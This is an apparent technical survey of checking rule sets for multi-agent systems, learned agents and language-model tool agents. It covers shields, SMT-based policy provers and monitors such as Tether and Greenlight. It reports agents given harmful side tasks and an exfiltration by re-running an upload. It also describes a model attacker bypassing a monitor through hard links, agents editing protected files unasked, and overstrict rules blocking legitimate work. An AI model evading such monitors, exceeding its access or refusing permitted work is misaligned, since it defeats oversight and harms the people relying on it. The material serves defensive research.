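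Most methods in Santos and colleagues' survey resolve a conflict by ranking the norms. Three principles come from law:

- The newer norm prevails over the older one.
- The more specific norm prevails over the more general one. A permission to eat asparagus with one's fingers, for example, overrides a general rule against eating with them.
- The norm from the higher authority prevails.

These principles can conflict, for instance when a junior manager's rule is newer than the director's. Designers then also have to rank the principles.

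Another option is to narrow one of the norms. Suppose an agent may not deploy a quantity X if 5 ≤ X < 10 but must deploy some X with 8 < X < 10. Narrowing the prohibition to 5 ≤ X ≤ 8 removes the overlap and leaves the rest of the prohibition in force.

Gaertner and colleagues' program narrows prohibitions and leaves obligations intact. The warehouse manager is still forbidden to deliver anything to the client except the 350 kilograms of copper. A prohibition that covers only one specific action cannot be narrowed, so the program deletes it. When an obligation ends, the program removes the exceptions that obligation caused, but it has no step for restoring a deleted prohibition. A temporary obligation could therefore cause the permanent loss of a safety rule. Gaertner and colleagues note that some systems may need to limit obligations instead.

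Other methods in the survey carry similar risks. One keeps the largest possible set of norms that don't conflict, so it could give up one vital rule to save two trivial ones. Others let the agent add up its goals, rewards and punishments and follow the norm with the best total. Whether the agent then keeps a safety rule depends on its goals and the size of the penalty.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes methods that can change or remove norms and try to preserve the most relevant and important ones. Even a sensible ranking by importance doesn't show that the remaining rules still secure the global objective. Feng and colleagues warn that fixing one problem can leave a set of rules too strict or insufficient.

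### A repair that causes a collision

This can happen in the corridor. The original pair of rules works: A eventually gets across, and B stays out until A is across and then follows. But if a hospital manager adds a rule that B must enter at the first step when it is carrying medicine, then whenever B has medicine, the rules require it to both enter and stay out at that step.

The new rule takes priority under all three principles, because it is more recent, more specific and, if the manager outranks the engineers, from a higher authority. The engineers therefore change B's old rule to "stay out until A is across, unless you are carrying medicine".

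The repaired rules remove the contradiction, but A's rule also allows A to enter at the first step, which was safe only because B stayed out. If both robots enter then, they collide. Both still comply with the repaired rules, because A gets across and B has entered on time.

If the older rule had prevailed, the medicine would have been late, but both robots would have crossed safely. The engineers can also keep the new rule if A can observe whether B is carrying medicine. They then have to add a rule that A stays out until B has crossed whenever B is carrying medicine. This changes the rule for A, which had no part in the original conflict, so a program that checks only the two conflicting norms would not find this repair. A sufficiency check on the complete set would at least reveal the collision.

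### Before deployment, during a run and after a change

Before deployment, engineers should check the rules first, since a compliance verdict means little if the rules contradict one another. They can then check models of the agents whose designs they know against them. The system meets its objective if the rules are sufficient, every agent complies with its rule in every run, and the models and the assumptions about the environment are accurate.

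Compliance checks at run time cover agents whose programs are unknown and catch errors in the models of the other agents. They also let each agent detect when it can no longer rely on another. If B breaks its promise and enters while A is still waiting, A can hold back, but if both enter at once, the alarm comes too late. Policy engines for language-model agents are meant to avoid this delay by checking each proposed action before the agent carries it out. When a global rule has been split between companies, as in the transport example, each company can check its own part.

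A change to the rules can undo earlier proofs, and the type of change determines what engineers have to check again:

| Change | What it can break | What it cannot break |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rule | joint satisfiability, realizability | sufficiency |
| Removing or weakening a rule | sufficiency, other agents' contracts | joint satisfiability |
| Replacing a rule | any of these | |

A new member can cause trouble even if the rules stay the same. The rules for A and B don't mention a third robot, so they can't keep it out of the corridor, and the records of A and B provide no evidence about how it will behave. If an existing agent takes on a second role, the norms for its two roles may conflict, even though each set was consistent by itself.

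In Venkatraman and Singh's scheme, an agent that leaves can delegate its commitments to another. Without delegation, the remaining agents may wait for something that will never happen. For example, if engineers withdraw A before it has crossed, B must stay out of the corridor forever. B's monitor will never report a violation, because B is not required to cross until A has.

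## Learned agents: why the proofs are harder

Engineers can prove that a hand-written program follows its rules by working through what it does in each situation. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training instead. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its policy, the function that chooses its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that mean little to a human reader.

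Learning doesn't affect every check. Whether the rules contradict one another, and whether they are sufficient, depends only on the rules, the objective and the environment, so engineers can settle both before training starts. The difficulty lies in showing that the trained agents keep the rules and reach the objective. The argument that this is harder for learned agents has six premises:

1. To prove that agents keep their rules and reach the objective, engineers need a model of what the agents do.
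2. Training produces a network, not a readable model.
3. Checking the network directly is feasible only for small systems.
4. Further training can invalidate a proof.
5. The facts that the rules mention, such as "B is inside", come from perception, which can be wrong.
6. The objective is often a reward and not a formula.

The usual approach is to restrict the agents' actions and leave their policies unverified. This works for safety rules but doesn't solve the problems with perception or the objective.

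### Checking the network itself

A learned agent's network weights determine its action for every observation, so running the network on an observation gives the action. Proofs are harder because there are too many possible observations to run the network on each one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs.

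To check a single decision, engineers specify a set X of observations and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network f fails if some x in X has f(x) in Y. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading that differs from the reading for that situation by at most a fixed amount of noise, and the robot must not drive forward on any of them. Deciding whether the network can fail is NP-hard, and the time an exact solver needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

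A faster method calculates upper and lower bounds on the outputs for all of X at once. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, the network is safe on X. Otherwise the bounds may be too loose, so the program splits X into smaller sets and recalculates the bounds for each, which can also take exponentially many steps.

Sampling is faster than exact methods but proves less. Marzari and colleagues compared methods for finding all the observations that lead to an unsafe action. On one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe region. The sampling result helps engineers decide where to train further, but a proof of safety must also cover the remaining 10%.

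Even a policy that passes at every single step can fail over a whole run, because small errors add up. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, check whole runs of several agents whose networks have memory. One of their examples shows why loose bounds get worse over time. At each step, a small network receives two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and calculates:

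- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- new z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + old z)

The value z starts at 0, and the task is to show that it is at most 2 after three steps. Bounding y₁ and y₂ separately gives y₁ at most 1 and y₂ at least 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3, which makes the check inconclusive. But x₂ − x₁ is never more than x₁ + x₂, so y₁ is never more than y₂, and z always stays at 0.

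An exact method keeps track of such connections by writing all the steps as one mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it can take exponential time, so Hosseini and colleagues first calculate the bounds that need little computation and use them to simplify the program. Their method was faster than earlier ones in every comparison, by up to a factor of ten. It also covers more cases than the method in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), which was for networks without memory.

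Hosseini and colleagues proved that the problem is decidable for rules that look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but undecidable for LTL in general. For hand-written agents with finitely many states, the corresponding problem is always decidable. With learned agents, the environment's state and the networks' memories consist of real numbers, so there can be infinitely many states.

Two partial methods still settle many cases. The first looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. For example, if both robots wait at the corridor and their networks' memories return to earlier values, the same steps can repeat forever. The second looks for a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave.

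### How many agents a checker can handle

Training can shrink the model that engineers have to check. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) builds the model from the initial state and adds only the states that the trained agents can reach. In one test, four agents each controlled a machine in a factory with two jobs to finish. The environment had 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and a standard model checker ran out of memory after 22 minutes. The trained agents could reach only about 11,600 of these states, and the check took 2 hours and 20 minutes.

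The agents had only a 58% chance of finishing both jobs. There was a 22% chance that two machines would work on the same job at once, which ended the run. Gross and colleagues were not trying to train the best possible agents, but the result shows why the check is useful, because the agents' average reward would not have revealed how often each kind of failure occurred.

The number of agents still severely limits the method. In a task where neighbours at a table share forks, it could handle 18 agents but not 19. Each agent had two actions, so the number of joint actions doubled with each added agent. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) avoids this growth for some systems by reducing a check for arbitrarily many agents to a check for a bounded number.

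Checking each agent separately would also avoid it. Marzari and colleagues define a team as unsafe if at least one agent's network can choose an unsafe action, so that programs can check each network independently. They leave open when this is enough to make the team safe, which is the same question of sufficiency that arises for hand-written agents. For example, two robots that each look before entering can both pass their checks and still collide.

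For some tasks, checking each agent separately is enough. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a task in which two agents must push a box together. The property to verify is that both agents choose "push" when they are in front of the box. If each agent does so, the joint property holds.

Engineers can also replace the network with a readable model. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains decision trees, which are sequences of simple yes-or-no tests, to imitate the networks, and then verifies the trees. The trees don't imitate the networks perfectly, and a proof about a tree doesn't cover the network's behavior on observations where the two differ. If the tree performs well enough, engineers can avoid this problem by deploying it instead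 of the network.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to check than the networks in these studies. According to Marzari and colleagues, transformers break the assumption that the network is made of linear pieces, and their decisions depend on histories of varying length.

### When training continues after the proof

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights. If the agent keeps learning, engineers need to know which changes keep the proof valid. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) answers this question for agents whose plans are finite graphs. An agent moves from one state of its plan to another when its own and the other agents' actions meet a condition, and learning changes these transitions.

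In Gordon's example, a far rover collects samples on another planet and hands them to an intermediate rover, which delivers them to a lander. One rule is that the intermediate rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the far rover hands something over, the lander eventually receives something. Gordon calls the first kind of rule an invariance property and the second a response property.

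The table shows which changes are certain to preserve a property that held before:

| Change to a plan | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete a transition or narrow its condition | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| add a transition or widen its condition | check again | check again | check again |
| move part of a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or let the agent stay where it is | preserved | check again | check again |
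| move part of a condition to a new transition to another state | check again | check again | check again |

Deleting a transition is safe because it can only remove traces. If every trace satisfied the property before, every remaining trace still does. However, Gordon acknowledges that the change may leave a useless plan. If no traces remain, every property holds vacuously.

A change that is safe in a single plan can be unsafe when each agent has its own plan, as the lander example shows. In the original plans, the lander transmits while the intermediate rover is taking in samples, then switches to receiving. Suppose the lander learns to remain in its transmitting state instead. By itself, the lander does nothing it couldn't do before. But the rover now moves on to its delivering state while the lander is still in its transmitting state, so the rover can deliver while the lander transmits,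 which breaks the rule.

For changes that need a new check, Gordon wrote programs that examine only what the change could have affected. The tests used random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which combine into 91,125 joint states. After a random change to one agent's plan, rebuilding the joint plan and checking an invariance property from scratch took 0.4 seconds on average, while the incremental check took less than 0.002 seconds. For response properties, the time fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds.

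The largest saving was for response properties after a condition in a shared plan had been widened. The full check took 48 minutes on average, while a quick test took about six millionths of a second, almost half a billion times less. This comparison overstates the quick test's advantage, because the full check searched for every violation and found 12,553 on average, while the quick test only accepted or rejected the change. The quick test never accepted a harmful change, but half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. An agent can tolerate many false alarms if trying another change takes almost no time.

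These guarantees don't carry over to neural networks. One training step changes many weights, and each weight can affect the action in many situations. In terms of Gordon's plans, a step may delete and add transitions throughout the graph, and nobody can tell which ones without examining the new network. Engineers who rely on a proof about the network therefore have to redo it after each round of training.

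### Restricting the actions instead

The main reply to the argument is that engineers can prove that a policy satisfies the rules without knowing how it will behave, provided they restrict its actions. Suppose every trace that can result from the actions a shield permits in each situation satisfies the rules. Any policy behind the shield can produce only those traces, so it satisfies the rules too. A shield therefore works like a deletion in Gordon's scheme. Engineers don't need to read or verify the network, and the proof holds after any amount of further training as long as the shield and the environment stay the same.

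The first premise is therefore too strong for safety rules. The studies of car platoons and circular contracts trained their agents behind shields, without verifying any of the networks. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the general problem as finding the policy with the highest return, or total reward, among those that satisfy a specification. A shield keeps training within the specification during this search.

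Marzari and colleagues note that the evidence so far comes mainly from small environments with discrete states. Engineers also need to show that the shield has an accurate model of the environment and receives correct information, and that the agents it constrains still reach their goal.

A shield allows an action because a model of the environment predicts where the action can lead. For example, a shield can let B enter the corridor while A is inside, because the model predicts that A will be across by the time B is inside. If A's wheels slip and it needs one more step, the robots collide, even though the shield permitted only actions that were safe in the model. Goodall and colleagues list as an open question what guarantees are possible when nobody knows how the environment behaves.

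Checking the network instead of using a shield has the same problem. Gross and colleagues' figure of 58% depends on their assumption that a machine breaks down for one time step in 10% of cases. If breakdowns are more common in a real factory, the figure is wrong even if the checker works perfectly.

Rules mention facts such as "B is inside", and a labelling function determines from the state whether each fact is true. In a simulation, the function can look up B's position. A real robot may need a camera and another neural network to detect B. If that network fails to recognise B, the shield lets A enter, and a monitor that uses the same network reports no violation even if the two collide.

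Gross and colleagues measured how errors in observations affect trained agents. They shifted the numbers in each agent's observations by 0.1, in the direction most likely to disturb its choice. They also trained further networks, called denoisers, to remove such disturbances. The table shows the probability of several failures:

| Failure | Clean observations | Disturbed | Disturbed, with denoiser | Clean, with denoiser |
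|---|---|---|---|---|
| factory jobs not finished | 42% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| factory budget runs out | 0.4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| not all trains arrive | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| conflict over a fork, or someone starves | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the fork task, the denoiser made failure certain even when nobody had disturbed the observations. Adding a safety component can therefore invalidate a proof about the original system, so engineers need to check the complete system.

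The disturbances were a mild test of perception because the observations were whole numbers, so rounding would have removed an error of 0.1. A camera can make a much larger error, such as missing a robot altogether. Gross and colleagues also disturbed only what the agents observed. Their checker used the true state to decide whether a failure had occurred, and a monitor on a real robot doesn't have access to that state.

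A proof can include perception by modelling it as part of the agent. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues combine a neural network for perception with conventional control logic and check the two together over a limited number of steps. This works if engineers can describe mathematically what the sensors receive in each state. They can do this for a distance reading, but nobody has a formula for all the images a robot's camera might record in a corridor.

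A policy that always waits passes every safety check of a collision shield without ever reaching its goal. Gordon similarly argued that blocking an action while the agent runs gives no assurance that the rest of the plan still serves the agent's goals. To prove that learned agents reach a goal, engineers need to know something about which permitted actions the agents choose, so the first premise still holds for the objective.

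In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) try to determine whether a group of agents has a strategy that achieves a goal. This is undecidable in general if the agents have incomplete information and can remember the past. Their program therefore checks the parts of the model in which the agents have complete information, and monitors test the rest of the goal while the system runs.

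A successful run proves that the agents can reach the goal if they all cooperate, though they may still fail next time. A failed run shows only that some ways of acting can end in failure. Ferrando and Malvone conclude from it that the agents cannot achieve the goal without cooperating, but this doesn't follow, because an agent acting alone might still have had a better strategy.

### When the objective is a reward

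If the objective is a formula, the local rules either leave it attainable or don't. A reward has no such dividing line, because a team can collect more of it or less. The natural measure of conflict is the return that the team gives up by following the rules. Let J be the highest expected return that any set of policies can achieve, and let J(R) be the highest among those that keep the rules R. The cost of the rules is:

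cost(R) = J − J(R)

If the measure is zero, the rules don't conflict with the objective. If no set of policies follows the rules, J(R) doesn't exist, and the conflict is within the rules themselves. The measure also covers objectives given as formulas. If a run earns 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of success, so J(R) is 0 if every set of policies that follows the rules is certain to fail.

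Goodall and colleagues use a small version of the game Pac-Man, in which the player gets 100 points for collecting the food, loses 1 at every other step, and must avoid a ghost to satisfy the safety rule. Suppose that the shortest route takes 10 steps but leads past the ghost, and that a safe detour takes 25. The returns are 100 − 9 = 91 and 100 − 24 = 76, so the rule lowers the best return by 15, which most people would accept. If the ghost blocks every route, the player cannot collect the food without breaking the rule. The best safe return in a 200-step game is then −200, which is 291 lower than the return without the rule.

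Some of the cost may come from the global safety requirement and some from local rules that are stricter than necessary. Take again the two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1,1) is unsafe, and suppose that the team earns the following:

| Joint action | Return | Allowed by the global safety rule? | Allowed if each agent must choose 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 12 | no | no |
| (1,0) | 10 | yes | no |
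| (0,1) | 6 | yes | no |
| (0,0) | 0 | yes | yes |

The global rule reduces the best return from 12 to 10, a loss that safety requires. The local rules reduce the best return to 0. The additional loss of 10 adds no safety, and better local rules could avoid it.

In larger systems, nobody can calculate the best possible returns, so researchers compare the returns of trained agents. If agents get lower returns with a shield, the shield may have blocked the best policy, or training may have failed to find the best policy that remained, and the comparison doesn't show which. A shield can even raise the measured return if it prevents early mistakes that would disrupt learning.

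### Rewards built from formulas

Designers can also start with a formula and turn it into a reward. A reward monitor follows the run and rewards the agent according to how well the run satisfies the formula. The simplest kind gives no reward until the run satisfies the formula. If a task takes hundreds of steps, an untrained agent may never reach that point, and then it gets no reward to learn from.

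Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, therefore use a version of LTL for finite runs in which every fact and every formula has a value from 0 to 1. The monitor calculates the values as follows:

- "Not p" has the value 1 minus the value of p.
- "p and q" has the lower of the two values.
- "Eventually p" has the highest value that p has reached so far.
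- "Always p" has the lowest value that p has had so far.

In the corridor, let "A is across" have the value 0 while A waits, ½ while A is inside and 1 once A is across, and likewise for B. The objective is that eventually A is across and eventually B is across. Suppose A goes first. When A is across and B is still waiting, the two parts have the values 1 and 0, and the whole formula has the value 0. It rises to ½ when B enters and to 1 when B is across, whereas the simplest monitor would have given no reward until the last step.

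A's crossing alone earned nothing, because "and" takes the lower value. Designers who want to reward it can give the monitor two formulas, each with its own weight.

In Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments, agents trained with graded rewards completed their tasks as well as agents trained with all-or-nothing rewards, and better in some environments. They sometimes also did better than agents with hand-designed rewards. The method needs only a labelling function, so it works with any learning algorithm, but any errors in the labels carry over into the rewards. Training makes these errors more serious, because an agent that happens to be rewarded for a wrong label learns to repeat whatever it did to get that reward.

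For safety formulas, the monitor's reward is fixed at zero or less from the first violation until the end of the run, so the agent can't make up for a collision by performing well afterwards. But the penalty is finite, so the policy with the highest expected return may still take risks. Suppose that entering the corridor at once gives a reward of 10 if there is no collision and −100 if there is one, and that the chance of a collision is 1%. The expected return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If waiting for the other robot gives 8, training favours entering at once. Designers can raise the penalty, but they need to know the probabilities to choose it well, and the agent will still collide while it is learning. A shield built from the same safety formula would block the entry regardless of the reward.

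## Rule sets for language-model agents

A language-model agent does most of its work by calling tools, such as programs that send email, change a booking or run commands on a computer. Each call is a structured request with named fields, for example an amount and an account number, so software can compare it with formal rules. But companies usually write their policies for people, in manuals and instructions. Turning such a policy into a working monitor takes three steps:

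1. A language model or an engineer translates the policy into formal rules.
2. A solver checks the rules before the agent starts work.
3. A policy engine, which is a kind of shield, compares every tool call with the rules and blocks those that break them.

As with other shielded agents, nobody has to verify the neural network. Safety depends on whether the rules are correct, and usefulness depends on whether the agent can still do its job while following them.

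### Asking a solver for a forbidden request

The checks in step 2 often use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical constraints over numbers, text and other data can all hold at once. Suppose a shop has two permission rules for its refund agent and one prohibition for the whole company:

- Small refunds: the agent may refund up to $100 to any customer.
- Premium refunds: the agent may refund up to $500 to a premium customer.
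- Prohibition: no customer may receive more than $200 without a manager's approval.

Engineers describe a request with three variables: "amount", a whole number of dollars, and "premium" and "approved", which are true or false. For each permission rule, they ask the solver for a request that the rule allows and the prohibition forbids:

| Rule | Constraints | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | amount ≤ 100; amount > 200; not approved | unsatisfiable |
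| Premium refunds | premium; amount ≤ 500; amount > 200; not approved | satisfiable, for example with amount = 201, premium = true, approved = false |
| Premium refunds, repaired | premium; amount ≤ 500; amount ≤ 200 or approved; amount > 200; not approved | unsatisfiable |

Here, "satisfiable" means that the rules allow a forbidden request. In the solver's example, a premium customer gets $201 without a manager's approval. The repaired rule requires approval above $200, and the solver then returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the rule never allows a forbidden request. The proof covers every amount, although the solver does not try each one. It searches for a combination of true and false statements that fits the formula, and a separate procedure checks whether any number fits the arithmetic in that combination.

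Engineers can compare two versions of a rule in the same way, by looking for a request that the versions treat differently. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example in its rule language, CEL, where the original rule allows network ports 80 and 443 only in production. Someone shortens it to "production and port 80 or port 443". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule also allows port 443 outside production.

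Many engines let a prohibition override any permission, so they would block the $201 refund even without the repair. Conflicts then appear as permissions that never take effect. To find them, engineers ask a solver for a request that a given rule permits and no prohibition forbids. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the permission never takes effect.

### What the current systems compare

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor outside the agent checks outbound requests and, according to NVIDIA, can let an agent read through an interface while blocking writes through it. A separate tool, the Policy Prover, uses the SMT solver Z3 to examine the policy in advance. According to its code contribution (OpenShell, 2026), the prover checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write despite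 read-only rules. Both checks compare the rules with a global requirement.

*Policy Prover*, a guide to the tool, explains why such faults are easy to miss. A policy combines rules for files, networks and programs, and one setting may override another that makes a folder read-only. In the developers' test, the prover found a data leak and a forbidden write in a policy written for the test. This confirms that the software works on known faults, but the test did not measure how often it finds unknown ones.

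A draft extension by OpenShell compares a proposed policy with a maximum policy, which limits what any policy may permit. A solver looks for a request that the proposed policy allows but the maximum policy does not. The extension can also check whether a new permission allows anything the current policy doesn't, so that people need to review only the changes that allow more.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released a preview of its Greenlight service in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts rules for AI agents from a company's procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a rule change, a team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Once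 the rules are in force, Greenlight checks each tool call and blocks access to any tool the team has not approved.

Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as permission to read customer records and permission to send email. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says the solver looks for such combinations in every order in which the agent could call its tools. If the service works as described, it checks rules against each other and against a global requirement, and it checks actions against the rules.

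AWS also has an older tool for rules written in its policy language, Cedar. When engineers attach a policy to a gateway, the tool analyses the whole set of policies, and AWS states that the operation fails if any are conflicting or redundant. Another AWS product checks language models' written answers against a formal policy. According to AWS, it returns "IMPOSSIBLE" for every request if the rules conflict. This safeguard is useful because a checker that tested only implication would approve any answer under contradictory rules.

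Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, concentrate on checking behaviour against rules. Their guard watches several agents and checks the messages between them as well as their actions. In one example, the policy "do not publish sensitive info" becomes:

not (sensitive_info and publish_content)

When an agent tries to publish a secret key, both facts are true, so the formula is false and the guard blocks the call. A language model decides whether each fact is true, so the guard can reach the wrong verdict even when its logic is correct. To save time, the guard re-evaluates only facts that seem relevant to the current message, plus any that the rules for the requested tool depend on.

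Whether the guard blocks a rule violation depends on how the violation's severity compares with a threshold, which varies with how suspicious the agent's recent behaviour has been. Yang and colleagues report that, on two benchmarks of web tasks and harmful requests, the guard was more accurate and raised fewer false alarms than guards built around a single agent.

The table adds two systems. Tether proves global requirements for a whole policy, and MANTRA compares two translations of the same manual.

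| System | Main comparison | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's Policy Prover | rules with a global requirement | the policy permits no request of the forbidden kind |
| Greenlight | rules with each other and with approved access | according to AWS, no order of tool calls leads outside the approved access |
| Tether | rules with seven global requirements | no permitted run breaks a requirement, however long it is |
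| QuadSentinel | messages and actions with rules | the guard found no violation serious enough to block this step |
| MANTRA | two translations of one manual | the translations agree on all runs up to a set length |

### Proofs about runs of any length

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which checking each command separately is not enough. An agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report, and then repeats the same upload command, which now leaks the inventory. Because the two upload commands are identical, a rule that ignores what happened earlier must either allow both or block both.

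Tether solves this by labeling every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. When an agent copies a file, the copy gets the original's label. The report is therefore Sensitive after the copy, and the engine blocks the second upload.

The text of a command may not reveal what it does, particularly if it runs another program. Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. It translates these calls into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and keeps the command's changes only if the policy allows every action. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This can cause false alarms but avoids missing a leak.

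The researchers wrote a policy with 24 rules and proved that it guarantees seven requirements, for example that Secret data never reaches the agent. The proofs work by induction. The agent itself has a label, which is the highest label of anything it has read:

1. At the start, the agent's label is at most Sensitive.
2. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise the agent's label.
3. The policy allows either action only if the data's label is at most Sensitive.
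4. The new label is the higher of the agent's old label and the data's label, so it is still at most Sensitive.

The same argument applies at every step, so it covers runs of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them. If a proof fails, a language model looks for a sequence of permitted actions that breaks the requirement.

All seven requirements are prohibitions, so the researchers also had to test whether agents could still work. They replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some of which had been given a harmful side task. For comparison, they ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands, both with its default rules and with the text of Tether's policy.

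| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

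The test favoured Tether in two ways. It included only runs whose actions Tether could trace, which left out background processes and databases, and it omitted attacks that break no data-flow rules, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect their content. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so it may do worse on new tasks.

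Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent edited protected files when the task had not asked it to. In another 17, the agent read secret or sensitive files, often by accident. A search through all files also opens the secret ones, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents.

The Lean proofs take the list of simple actions as given and do not show that it is complete. To test its completeness, the researchers had another language model try to get past Tether. The attacking model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Lean could not have found this gap because the action was missing from the formal model.

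Greenlight's guarantees have similar limits, and Dickson credits AWS's documentation with stating them openly. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof does not cover a faulty identity check that returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a name does not cover another spelling. Some questions have no conclusive answer, and the permission check covers only the gateway that the engineers specify.

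### Why translation is the weak step

A proof covers the formal rules and not the sentences they came from. In the refund example, "no customer may receive more than $200 without a manager's approval" became a limit on each request. Two separate refunds of $150 keep to that limit but give the customer $300. If the company meant a limit on the total, the solver's proof is still correct, but it is about the wrong rule. The right formula adds a variable for what the customer has already received, and forbids an unapproved refund if

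already received + amount > 200

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and conclude that writing the specification is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, which shows that a formula can be grammatically correct and still have the wrong meaning. Planning problems differ from permission rules, so a company can't use this figure to estimate how many of its own rules will be wrong.

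*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) provides more direct evidence on permission rules. They used a language model to extract rules for tool calls from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. Of the candidate rules, 36.7% for the airline (29 of 79) and 13.2% for the retailer (7 of 53) could not work as written. One policy required agents to authenticate the user before any action, which the model turned into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that perform the login, so no conversation could get past the login step. Like the courtesy rules in the corridor, this rule is consistent but makes the objective unattainable.

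The problem persisted in a separate extraction with a more capable, leading model, where six of 91 candidates depended on a field that their tool did not have. Yu and colleagues found all these structural faults without a solver, by comparing each rule with the tool definitions.

Other faults appear only in use. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules on recorded runs to find any that would have blocked legitimate work. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that had completed their task. Replay can expose rules that are too strict, but not those that are too weak. On a set of travel tasks, an attacker added a calendar entry because a rule's formal condition was weaker than the clause it came from.

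Ambiguous wording also makes compliance hard to measure. Without a policy engine, 66.3% of the airline agent's calls that changed data broke the policy. A more permissive reading of the clause on user confirmation lowers that figure to 36.8% for the same behaviour.

Yu and colleagues handle ambiguity by extracting the rules repeatedly and discarding those that too few attempts produce. This removed 3.8% of the candidate rules for the airline and 1.9% of those for the retailer. It filters out interpretations that vary between attempts, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

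Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have language models produce two formal versions of the same passage independently. One is a set of checks for a particular task, and the other is a model of the whole procedure. In their example, a manual for buying hardware requires employees to use items in stock before ordering new ones. If the requested monitor is in stock, the checks should reject any run that creates a purchase order. An SMT solver then searches for two kinds of disagreement:

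- a run that passes all the checks but is impossible in the model, which suggests that the checks are too weak or the model too strict;
- a run that is possible in the model but fails one check, which suggests the opposite.

Language models repair the disagreements, and a person steps in only if that fails. Anand and colleagues used the method to build 285 test tasks in six domains, some with manuals of more than 50 pages. The solver checks only runs up to a chosen length, and it cannot detect a misreading that both versions share. In the refund example, both versions could easily contain a limit on each request.

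AWS's checker for written answers translates an answer into values for the policy's variables and then tests them against the rules, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*. When an answer is ambiguous, the checker can return "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS" instead of choosing one reading. AWS has also linked each policy to passages in the source document so that people can review the rules more easily. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) claims up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. That figure measures accuracy on answers, and a policy that misstates its source could still score well if the test used the policy as its standard.

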